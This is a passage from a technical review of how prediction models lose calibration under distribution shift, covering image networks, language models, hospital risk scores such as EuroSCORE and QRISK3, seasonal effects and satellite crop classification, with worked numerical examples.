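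In the 2021 study, the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on several naturally shifted datasets, such as drawings and other artistic renditions of the same classes. The study compared different networks, whereas Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of getting probabilities from the same basic network. This may explain why Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

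In the three best families, ECE rose much less under corruption than the error rate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* therefore suggests that falling accuracy may be the bigger practical problem for these models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, says instead that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy under shift. It bases this on a worked example of label shift, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

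A small part of any measured rise in ECE can also come from the fall in accuracy. Outcomes vary more when predictions are right half the time than when they are right 90% of the time, so the observed accuracy in each bin is noisier. With 400 images in each of 100 bins, about what the 2021 study had for ImageNet, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average ECE of 1.2% if its accuracy were 90% in every bin, and 2.0% if it were 50%. This difference is too small to explain the large increases in the table above, but it matters when comparing two models whose ECEs differ by a percentage point.

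### Models that start out underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This complicates the usual account, in which a network starts overconfident and shift makes it more so. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the photographs and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%.

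When the photographs were corrupted, the newer networks became less accurate but their ECE fell. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected later using the original procedure. The newer networks' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on that set, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

Hekler and colleagues explain this as two errors that partly cancel. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, and these networks begin with too little confidence. Invented figures show how temperature scaling can then do harm:

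| Images | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Corrupted | 70% | 68% | 78% |

Scaling removes a gap of nine points on ordinary images but widens the gap from two points to eight on corrupted images, because it removes the underconfidence that happened to offset the effect of the shift. Measurements on EVA showed a similar effect. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images raised its ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth, compared with no scaling. The other recalibration methods in the study also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels.

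A falling ECE therefore doesn't mean that these networks recognise unfamiliar images. ECE also depends on the images the network was trained on. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it does for older models. They attribute the robustness found earlier to extensive pretraining on similar images, not to the architecture. They didn't test these causes separately, so the disagreement with the 2021 study over architecture remains open.

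### Changes of hospital, scanner and drawing style

Artificial corruptions are easy to control, but results on them don't always hold for the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. For example, they trained models to assess breast density on images from one type of mammography machine and tested them on images from others. They trained other models on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from two more. In another task, they trained on photographs of objects and tested on clip art, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Several of the shifts also changed how common each class was, so they combine types of shift that are separate in the theory.

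The study compared five ways of training. Standard training rewards a model for giving as much probability as possible to the correct class. Label smoothing softens this target:

new target = (1 − λ) × old target + λ / number of classes.

With the study's value of λ = 0.05 and five classes, the target is 0.96 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation has a similar purpose, but it adds a penalty for predictions that concentrate on a few classes. Among models without recalibration, those trained with both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of those seven, their ECE was half that of models trained the standard way. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat the standard one.

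More surprisingly, Roschewitz and colleagues improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks by adding unrelated photographs of textures to the labelled data used to fit the temperature for recalibration. They added about one texture image for every ten ordinary ones, and assigned equal probability to every class as the "correct" answer for each texture image.

For temperature scaling, a simple explanation is that the texture images raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image, shifted or not. Lower confidence improves calibration if a shift makes the model overconfident, but worsens it if there is no shift. The study found that on several tasks, the methods that did best on shifted images had a noticeably higher ECE on ordinary ones. The same reasoning suggests that texture images could worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

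Specialised methods added little. Energy-based scaling sets a separate temperature for each image based on the size of the network's raw scores. In its original form, it uses unrelated images during fitting. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same images, and a statistical test across tasks and models found no significant differences between the recalibration methods that used them. Another method adjusts the temperature according to how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal representation. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some results on tissue slides worse and had little effect on several other tasks.

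Fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted images. Averaging three models in an ensemble did too, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Under shift, applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better than applying it to the average. Recalibration with texture images further improved fine-tuned foundation models under shift, but it often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence.

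### How large the errors can become

A network's calibration error on familiar images is a poor guide to how large the error can be on very different ones. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) calibrated networks on one or more types of image, then measured ECE on those types and on a new one.

| Training images | New images | ECE on training types | ECE on new type |
|---|---|---|---|
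| Two collections of digits (USPS and SVHN) | A third collection of digits (MNIST) | 1.54% | 16.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches | Photographs | 3.84% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same classes | 1.47% | 55.8% |

The first figure in the table may not be a separate measurement, because the paper reports the same value, with the same standard deviation, for a network calibrated with labels from the new digits. The increases in the other two rows do not depend on it.

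Temperature scaling barely reduced errors of this size. Three networks trained on two collections of handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers had ECEs of 61.9%, 68.2% and 80.8%. After temperature scaling on the handwritten digits, the ECEs were 61.3%, 68.1% and 77.2%. These errors partly reflect poor digit recognition. If all of the last network's original error was overconfidence, it was right on at most 19.2% of the house numbers, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits.

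Dong and colleagues' own method used unlabelled images of house numbers and reduced the three errors to 21.5%, 36.8% and 38.4%. A second output of the network estimates each image's true probabilities. To keep the model calibrated under covariate shift, training penalises differences between the two populations' average estimates at each score. However, the second output learns only from the labelled handwritten digits, so its estimates may be wrong for house numbers. Networks calibrated with the house-number labels had errors of about 1% or less, so most of the remaining error comes from not having labels for the new images, a limitation the theory predicts.

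### What counts as a language model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of an answer's letter can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, and it will write something like "80%". This stated confidence can differ from the token probability, so showing that one is well calibrated does not show that the other is.

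Token probabilities are harder to use when the answer is free text, because they apply to a particular wording rather than to its meaning. If a model gives "Paris" and "It is Paris" a probability of 45% each, its total probability for the answer Paris is 90%. One remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* summarises early results, from 2022 and 2023, as showing that larger language models tended to be better calibrated until developers trained them on human preferences, which harmed calibration at every size. Preference training adjusts a model to give answers that people rate more highly. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text.

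A simple case shows why the two kinds of training could have different effects. Suppose that one of two possible answers is right 70% of the time, and the model gives it probability q. Pretraining minimises the average log loss,

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the calibrated value. Now suppose that the model picks answers with those probabilities and receives one point whenever it is right. Its average reward is

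0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Training for reward alone would therefore push the model towards certainty. Real preference training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits this effect. People's ratings also reward many things besides correctness, so the example gives a direction and not a size.

Poor calibration after preference training still occurs in some more recent models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) studies four open, preference-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The models were chosen partly because their calibration was notably poor, so the results don't show how widespread the problem is.

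### New languages and subjects

For a language model, a shift can be a change of language, subject or answer format. When a test changes several of these at once, researchers cannot tell which one made calibration worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* keeps the answer format fixed, so that only the questions differ between training and testing.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests how well calibration transfers between languages. It divides a multilingual set of mathematics problems into two groups of languages in four different ways, for example Romance languages against all others. For each division, it fits a calibration method on one group and tests it on the other, then swaps the groups, for eight experiments in total. The method learns from agreement between a model's own answers and doesn't need the correct answers.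 Averaged across models and language groups, it had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for the models' raw token probabilities.

These figures show that a calibration method can remain useful in languages it was not fitted on. Part of the raw probabilities' error of 0.14 may have been present in every language, so the figures do not measure how much the change of language added to it.

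The researchers also tested a version of the method based on token probabilities. It had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the main version under every kind of shift tested. When they moved it from one set of mathematics problems to another, it did even worse than the raw token probabilities. The researchers suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. Temperature scaling had a similar problem on the advertising data, where a correction that suited the original data made calibration worse on the altered data.

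Training can also target calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems to give calibrated confidence before and after working through a problem. It tested them on difficult science questions (GPQA) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). The gains in calibration carried over to both, although the reliability diagrams for TriviaQA still showed a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The paper treats a third test, on short factual questions, as a more extreme shift that needs separate interpretation.

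*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tested a smaller change of subject. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on easy science questions, then tested it on harder science questions, a second set of science questions and questions about everyday knowledge. It reports that its training method kept the model's calibration effective on all of these. On corrupted CIFAR images, the method had a lower ECE than most of its competitors at every level of corruption. Like *CALIBER*, the paper evaluates its own method, so independent tests would be stronger evidence that such gains transfer.

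### Does size protect calibration?

Larger models do not always stay calibrated under distribution shift. The best evidence that size helps comes from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where the larger models in most image-model families were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but better calibrated under strong corruption, especially after temperature scaling.

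Roschewitz and colleagues found the opposite among models trained from scratch, whose calibration tended to worsen as size increased. They also compared two Vision Transformers of the same size and found that the one that started from a foundation model was better calibrated than the one trained from scratch, so its advantage must have come from pretraining. Pretraining may also explain part of the disagreement over size. Most of the model families in the 2021 study were pretrained on large general datasets, and a large network may need that much data before its size becomes an advantage. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

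The network with an ECE of 55.8% on sketches was a large Vision Transformer, from the same family whose calibration remained good in the 2021 tests. The two papers trained and calibrated their networks differently, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but the sketch result shows that size and architecture alone do not prevent poor calibration.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examined four families of language models, with sizes from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. It measured whether the uncertainty in the text a model generates matches the model's average log loss on text that people wrote, which is a different quantity from the ECE. The error changed predictably with model size, but the predicted rate of improvement depended heavily on the type of text. In the paper's theory, the error scales as a power of model size, with an exponent of −0.10 for stories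 and −0.33 for programming problems, and the paper's measurements were fairly close. A model ten times as large would therefore have an error 21% smaller on stories and 53% smaller on programming problems. The study mainly used models without preference training and did not test shifted data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, nobody has yet established whether the ECE follows a similar law.

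## Risk models that drift over months and years

In hospitals, the patients, treatments and record-keeping all change together, whereas in the image tests researchers chose what to change and by how much. Researchers usually study the effect by fitting a model to one period's records, leaving it unchanged, and comparing its predictions with later patients' outcomes. Most often, the AUROC barely changes while the predicted risks become too high. The causes vary, and the work needed to repair the model depends on the cause.

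### Seven kinds of model in the same hospitals

In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) tested whether some modelling methods stay calibrated longer than others. They used seven methods to model the risk of death within 30 days of admission to hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for former members of the armed forces. The methods included ordinary logistic regression, versions of it that penalise large coefficients, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network. The researchers fitted the models to admissions from 2006 and applied them, unchanged, to admissions from 2007 to 2013.

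A companion study did the same for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers built the models on admissions from 2003 and tracked their performance up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

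Those two rates give a rough idea of the size of the drift. A model calibrated in 2003 that still predicted 7.7% on average in 2012 would have overestimated risk by about 24%. If the fall in the base rate were the only change, the calibration intercept would have moved from 0 to about −0.23. The real overestimate may have been larger, because the patients also became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, which would tend to raise a model's predictions.

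In the mortality study, the neural network stayed calibrated and the other models drifted. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both outcomes, reports a less sharp contrast. In it, every method lost some calibration, but random forests and neural networks lost less than the regressions. The exception was a logistic regression for mortality with an L2 penalty, which drifted about as little as the random forest. An L2 penalty keeps the coefficients small by adding the sum of their squares to the quantity that training minimises. Since such a model is no more flexible than ordinary logistic regression, flexibility cannot be the only thing that protects a model from drift.

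The mortality and kidney injury models also drifted for different reasons. Davis and colleagues attributed the drift in the mortality models to changes in case mix, the kinds of patients the hospitals admitted. This is covariate shift, which harms a model less the closer its predictions are to each patient's true risk. For kidney injury, the calibration of the different modelling methods diverged as the associations between the inputs and the outcome changed. Under this conditional shift, even a model that fitted the 2003 patients perfectly would have been wrong about later ones.

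The thesis also found that overprediction increased as event rates fell. This is nearly true by definition, because average overprediction is the average prediction minus the event rate, which grows whenever the event rate falls and the predictions don't fall as much. The correlation therefore doesn't identify a cause. Better treatment could lower the event rate, but so could a change in how doctors record the outcome.

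A falling event rate can also matter where staff use only the ranking. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a risk score that the VA uses across the country, with a threshold at the 90th percentile of risk. Over the study period, true positives fell from 1.8% to 1.4% of all the people scored. If the threshold selected exactly a tenth of those people, the number who later had the event fell from 18 to 14 in every 100 selected. This could happen just because the event became rarer, so the figure doesn't show whether the score got worse at ranking people.

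### Level drift and structural drift

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, distinguish between two ways in which a risk model can go out of date. A logistic model has the form

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where α sets the overall level of risk and each β is the weight of one input. Level drift is a change in α. To correct it, an analyst adds one number to every patient's log-odds. Structural drift is a change in the weights, and no single number can correct that, so the analyst has to estimate the weights again.

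Liberski and colleagues looked for both in a registry of intensive care units in Silesia, a region of southern Poland. It contains 25,344 admissions from September 2010 to January 2020, and 43.4% of them ended in death in the unit. Mortality is high partly because Poland has few intensive-care beds for its population and reserves them for very ill patients. The registry kept the same definitions of its variables throughout, which matters because a new definition can look like a change in risk. They sorted the admissions by date and divided them into five periods with equal numbers of patients.

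They first examined 48 patient characteristics one at a time, using odds ratios. An odds ratio divides the odds of death among patients with a characteristic by the odds among those without it. For 22 characteristics, the ratio differed between periods by more than chance would explain, after a correction for running many tests. The ratio for cardiac arrest as a reason for admission rose from 2.58 in the first period to 4.00 in the last, and the ratio for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46.

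These changes don't necessarily mean that a condition became more or less dangerous. The odds ratio for arterial hypertension rose from 0.85, which suggests a protective effect, to 1.12. But doctors recorded hypertension for 37.5% of patients in the first period and 61.1% in the last, so the diagnosis came to cover a broader group of people. The number of hospital units sending data also fell from 29 to 15, while a regional cancer unit contributed more patients. The change for cancer was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for each patient's unit. Only six of the 22 changes remained significant after adjustment for both the unit and the patients' other recorded characteristics.

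Liberski and colleagues then combined 37 characteristics in one model. They fitted it to the first period and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two periods and tested it on the third, and so on.

| Measure | Result on periods the model had not seen |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795 |
| Calibration slope | 0.99 to 1.19 |
| Calibration intercept, last period | −0.204 |
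| Average predicted mortality, last period | 44.4% |
| Observed mortality, last period | 40.5% |

They conclude that the model suffered level drift, not structural drift. An intercept of −0.204 means that a patient given a predicted risk of 50% should have been given about 45%. The highest slope, 1.19, is noticeably above the ideal of 1, but its effect is modest. With an intercept of 0, it would change a prediction of 80% to 84%.

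The average prediction for the last period is almost the same as the 44.2% mortality in the four earlier periods combined. The patients had visibly changed, but their predicted risk was about the same as before. The fall in deaths must therefore have come from something outside the model, such as better care, a drop in severity that the registry didn't capture, or the different set of hospitals.

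It may also have come partly from record-keeping. In the last period, 756 of the 5,069 admissions have an outcome code whose meaning the researchers could not confirm. They counted these patients as survivors, which is plausible because other fields describe them as discharged in good condition. Leaving them out would have raised mortality in that period to 47.6%. The average prediction would have changed too, so this doesn't prove that the model was underestimating the risk, but the main evidence of level drift depends on how two units coded their outcomes.

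A slope close to 1 is also weaker evidence of stable weights than it appears. Suppose a model uses two warning signs, A and B, which occur independently, each in half the patients. It gives log-odds of −2 to patients with neither sign and adds 1 for each sign. Later, the true weight of A rises to 1.5 and that of B falls to 0.5.

| Patients | Predicted risk | New frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 12% | 12% |
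| Only A | 27% | 38% |
| Only B | 27% | 18% |
| Both signs | 50% | 50% |

Of patients with a predicted risk of 27%, 28% now have the event. The reliability diagram still looks nearly perfect, the calibration slope is 0.99, the intercept is 0.03 and the AUROC has hardly changed. Yet the predictions are off by about 11 percentage points for patients with only A and 9 for those with only B, and these two groups together make up half the population.

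Something like this may have happened in Silesia, where 15 of the 37 weights in the combined model changed significantly when Liberski and colleagues allowed them to vary by period. They suggest that the overall score held up because the changes partly offset each other. A stable overall score is good enough for comparing a hospital's total deaths with its expected deaths, but it is weaker evidence that the model estimates a single patient's risk well. To test that, an analyst would have to check calibration separately within groups, such as patients admitted after a cardiac arrest.

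### Long declines in heart disease and surgical deaths

Level drift can become very large over a longer time or when care changes faster. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| Time | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Predicted ÷ observed |
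|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

The gap between predicted and actual death rates grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. The actual rate fell by 1.3 points, while the predicted rate rose by 2 points because surgeons were operating on patients whose recorded characteristics put them at higher risk.

The most likely explanation for this combination is conditional shift, in which surgery became safer for patients with the same recorded risk factors. If label shift alone had reduced deaths, the patients as a whole would have looked healthier and the average prediction would have fallen too. A change in case mix doesn't easily explain the combination either, because a mix that looks riskier should normally bring more deaths.

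Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, looked for a similar problem in the methods behind QRISK3, a later version of the British QRISK2 model. QRISK3's developers used data from 1998 to 2015 without allowing for any change in risk over those years. Pate and colleagues studied about 3.9 million patients in England who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never taken statins, which lower cholesterol. They fitted a model with QRISK3's inputs to patients who entered the study before 2010 and used it to predict the five-year risk of those who entered later. The model substantially overestimated the later patients' risk.

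They then added each patient's date of entry to the model. In its simplest form, the new model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β_T × entry date + β_X × other inputs),

where h(t) is the rate at which disease occurs t years after entry and h₀(t) is a baseline rate common to all patients. If β_T is negative, each later year of entry lowers everyone's rate by the same factor, so the model treats level drift as a steady trend. This correction reduced the later patients' average predicted risk by 35.7% for women and 33.2% for men, and removed most of the miscalibration.

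Whether doctors should use the corrected predictions depends on why the risk fell. More patients were starting statins during the study. If the drugs caused the decline, a model corrected for it would predict lower risks, and doctors would then stop offering the treatment that had lowered the risk. To test this, the researchers used a marginal structural model, which estimates what the risk would be if nobody took statins. It reweights the records so that starting the drug no longer depends on how a patient's health has changed since entering the study.

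With this adjustment, including the trend still lowered the predicted risks by 33.3% for women and 32.7% for men, so statins explain little of the decline. The result assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the prescriptions and the disease.

The estimated trend by entry date may partly reflect changes in who entered the study and how much doctors recorded. Patients entered on 1 January 1998, on their 25th birthday or a year after registering with their practice, whichever came last. Those who entered after 2010 were therefore young adults or people who had joined a practice fairly recently. Their average age was 37, compared with 43 for men and 45 for women in the earlier group. The model accounts for age, but people who have recently moved may also be healthier in ways it doesn't capture. Doctors also recorded more, and the share of men with no recorded smoking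 status fell from 41% to 10%. These changes are unlikely to explain the whole trend, because other researchers have also reported falling rates of heart attack and stroke.

A model with a built-in trend works only while the trend continues. In the Silesian registry, mortality in the five periods was 44.2%, 42.7%, 44.4%, 45.3% and 40.5%. A straight line fitted to the first four rises to about 45.4% in the fifth, so correcting for that trend would have made the overestimate worse. The weights of individual characteristics also changed irregularly. Of the 22 odds ratios that changed, only the one for cancer moved in the same direction throughout.

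### The pandemic

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined how models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury performed during the COVID-19 pandemic at two hospitals with different patient populations. The researchers trained the models on earlier years and calibrated them with Platt scaling. Although the pandemic changed hospitals within weeks, the AUROC was stable, and the changes in calibration were either small or made no difference to clinical usefulness.

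This shows that not every clinical model soon becomes unusable. The models may still have drifted somewhat, because a model can lose calibration without changing which patients cross the treatment threshold. The delirium and sepsis datasets were also small, so a modest loss of calibration would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Calibration was less stable in three VA models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia in surgical patients. *Emerging algorithmic bias* follows the models from 2014 to 2023, with each recalibrated whenever monitoring showed it was needed. It reports two recalibrations each for the readmission and pneumonia models in 2020, but none for the mortality model. The timing suggests that the pandemic affected some outcomes more than others, but this is weak evidence because the readmission model had also needed two recalibrations in 2014.

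### Whether calibration fails first in systems already in use

Most of these studies applied a model to old records, so no doctor saw its predictions at the time. In daily use, doctors may act on a prediction and alter the outcome, and a change in hospital software can delay or remove an input. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, reports on four systems in daily use.

Kopanitsa reports that all four systems produced predictions for actual patients within one large healthcare organisation, and that the data came from its routine records and system logs. The study excluded experimental systems, systems that ran without showing their output to anyone, and systems whose owners retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study. An ethics committee at the Almazov Centre, a medical research institution in St Petersburg where Kopanitsa works, approved the study. But the paper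 identifies the systems only as A, B, C and D, and access to the patient data is restricted, so outsiders can't easily confirm what the systems were or how staff used them.

Kopanitsa compared each system's performance before deployment with its performance during and after the first six months of use. For each month, the study calculated the AUROC, the calibration intercept, the calibration slope, the share of missing inputs and the delay before data arrived. It then tested which of the monthly indicators were associated with changes in the slope.

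None of the four systems maintained its pre-deployment performance. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before the AUROC changed detectably. Level drift would produce this order, since a change in the intercept does not affect the ranking.

The order may also depend on what an analyst can detect in a month of data. Suppose a model with an AUROC of 0.75 makes predictions for 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have the event. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, is about 0.11 for the calibration intercept and 0.03 for the AUROC. With one month's data, the analyst would probably detect that the model was overestimating risk by a third, but could easily mistake a fall in the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.71 for noise. If both problems began on the same day, the analyst would notice the calibration error first.

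In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data were early signs of deterioration, and changes of this kind were more strongly associated with it than changes in the patient population were. Plausibly, a model without a recent laboratory result uses an old or default value, so its prediction no longer reflects the patient's condition. But the association doesn't establish that the missing inputs caused the errors. A new records system could interrupt the flow of laboratory results and also change how staff document outcomes, making the model look worse even if its predictions were as good as before. Four systems in one organisation are too few to separate these explanations.

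Monitoring missing inputs is faster than monitoring outcomes, because a hospital can count missing inputs when the model makes a prediction but may wait weeks or months for outcomes. However, the count cannot show whether the predicted probabilities have become too high or too low, because checking that requires outcomes.

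## Seasonal change

Seasonal change can distort a model's probabilities as badly as years of drift, and an annual check can miss it because it reverses within the year. Suppose a model gives every patient a 15% risk of pneumonia, but the true risk is 20% in the winter half of the year and 10% in the summer half. If equal numbers of patients arrive in each half, 15% have pneumonia over the whole year, so the model is perfectly calibrated on annual data and its ECE is zero. Its predictions are still five percentage points too low in winter and five too high in summer, with calibration intercepts of about +0.35 and −0.46 respectively. A clinic that treats patients whose predicted risk is above 18% would treat nobody, although every winter patient has a true risk of 20%.

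A season can change the base rate (label shift), the mix of inputs (covariate shift) or what the same inputs mean (conditional shift). *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) cites an earlier example of conditional shift, about a shop that sells Christmas gifts. A customer who has bought nothing for three months may well be lost if it is the end of December, but probably not if it is the end of June. A model can learn this difference only if the date is one of its inputs.

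Checking calibration separately for each month would reveal such errors, but each month has few cases. In the pneumonia example, the observed frequency for a winter month with 100 patients has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. With 600 patients over the whole winter half, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Periods that cover both winter and summer hide the errors again by averaging them together. The Silesian intensive-care study divided its admissions into periods of nearly two years on average, so its results cannot show whether the model's predictions were too low every winter and too high every summer.

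### The same fields in and out of season

Satellite crop maps depend heavily on when the images are taken, because fields that look alike in one month can look very different in another. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the timing is wrong. The study tested Prithvi-EO-2.0, a 600-million-parameter model that NASA and IBM developed and pretrained on a large archive of satellite images. The released crop-mapping version was fine-tuned on about 5,000 samples from the United States to assign each pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn, forest or open water. Its input is three images of the same place from different dates. The researchers gave it no dates or coordinates, to match how it was fine-tuned.

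For each of eight sites, the study assembled two sets of three images from the same year, one from the local growing season and one from outside it. Both resulting maps were compared with the same reference map, so the correct answers did not change. The table shows the in-season figure first and the off-season figure second. Its last column, entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the 13 classes.

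| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Entropy with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84% → 36% | 85% → 76% | 0.004 → 0.401 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76% → 10% | 78% → 57% | 0.027 → 0.463 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 69% → 56% | 66% → 64% | 0.030 → 0.076 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 46% → 23% | 57% → 52% | 0.113 → 0.295 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69% → 43% | 75% → 62% | 0.059 → 0.185 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
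| Giurgiu, Romania | 43% → 19% | 62% → 61% | 0.187 → 0.423 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy, France | 56% → 53% | 59% → 56% | 0.032 → 0.028 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 64% → 48% | 67% → 61% | 0.025 → 0.129 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

Accuracy fell at every site. Mean confidence also fell, but at seven of the eight sites it fell at most about half as much as accuracy. At those seven, the off-season ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, apart from rounding. Underconfidence in some bins would have made the ECE larger than that difference, so the model was overconfident at practically every level of confidence. At Thizy, the eighth site, accuracy and confidence fell almost equally. Its off-season images, like those for Wichita Falls, were among the closest to the growing season.

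Kolluru and colleagues describe the result as a silent failure, which is a little too strong for Urbana, where mean confidence dropped by 21 points. But a user couldn't tell from the confidence alone how bad the map was. The off-season map of Urbana and the in-season map of Dimmitt both had a mean confidence of 57%, but the Urbana map was 10% accurate and the Dimmitt map was 46% accurate.

The researchers also counted the pixels that the model got wrong with a confidence of at least 50%. The share of such pixels in the off-season maps ranged from 12% at Thizy to 51% at Kearney and Urbana. A calibrated model also makes such errors, for example on 40% of the pixels to which it gives 60% confidence, so the share at Thizy is compatible with good calibration. The share at Kearney and Urbana is too high for a calibrated model, whose errors at this level of confidence can cover at most half of the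 map.

Much of the error at Kearney came from the class "other". The model assigned this class to less than 1% of the in-season map but 39% of the off-season map, where its mean confidence was 77% and almost all of these labels were wrong. At Urbana, the model labelled 28% of the off-season map as fallow land, with a mean confidence of 60%, and almost all of these labels were also wrong.

Off season, the model's performance fell far more for crops than for other kinds of land. Crop classes kept only 12–19% of their in-season F1 score, while classes such as open water and natural vegetation kept 66–93%. The F1 score combines the share of a class's predicted pixels that are correct with the share of its actual pixels that the model finds. A lake is recognisable in a single image, but to tell crops apart the model relies on how fields change as plants grow, which images from outside the growing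 season don't show.

A separate experiment at 20 sites supports that explanation. Even within the growing season, accuracy averaged 49% when the images were about 15 days apart and 60% when they were about 75 days apart. Images taken close together are nearly identical, so they reveal little about growth.

### What dropout entropy showed

Kolluru and colleagues also looked for a better warning signal than confidence. They ran the model 20 times with dropout and calculated the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.56, when 13 classes share it equally. The model's entropy was higher off season at all eight sites, including Thizy. They therefore recommend uncertainty estimates from dropout or ensembles over ordinary confidence wherever the timing might be wrong.

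The evidence for dropout is weaker than it may appear. Mean confidence also moved in the right direction at all eight sites, so direction alone does not favour entropy over mean confidence. The dropout runs chose the same class as the ordinary model for 98–99.6% of pixels. The study compared the entropy of the dropout runs with the ordinary model's confidence, not with the entropy of its probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the signal came from dropout and how much from using entropy.

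A single alarm threshold on entropy for all sites would not have worked either. At Kearney, the ECE rose to 0.401 with off-season images, but the entropy was 0.76, lower than at six of the other seven sites with correctly timed images. To notice the problem, a user would need a normal value for Kearney itself, for example from an earlier year's in-season images.

The matched design isolates timing well because each pair shares the same place, year and reference map. But the eight sites were selected by whether suitable images existed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur in practice. The reference maps also contain errors. The study covers one model, and the researchers suggest that the lack of date and location information may have contributed to its poor results outside its training data.

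They also attribute much of the model's lower accuracy in Europe to the timing of the images. Across the 37 sites in the wider study, accuracy averaged 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe. The paired experiment partly supports this explanation, but the two European sites reached only 43% and 56% even with images that matched the local season, so timing cannot explain the whole difference.

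### A weather model that stayed calibrated

In a test on weather forecasts, leaving out a season did much less harm. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, used ClimaX, a model pretrained on global weather and climate data, to forecast three days ahead. They forecast a measure of the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level.

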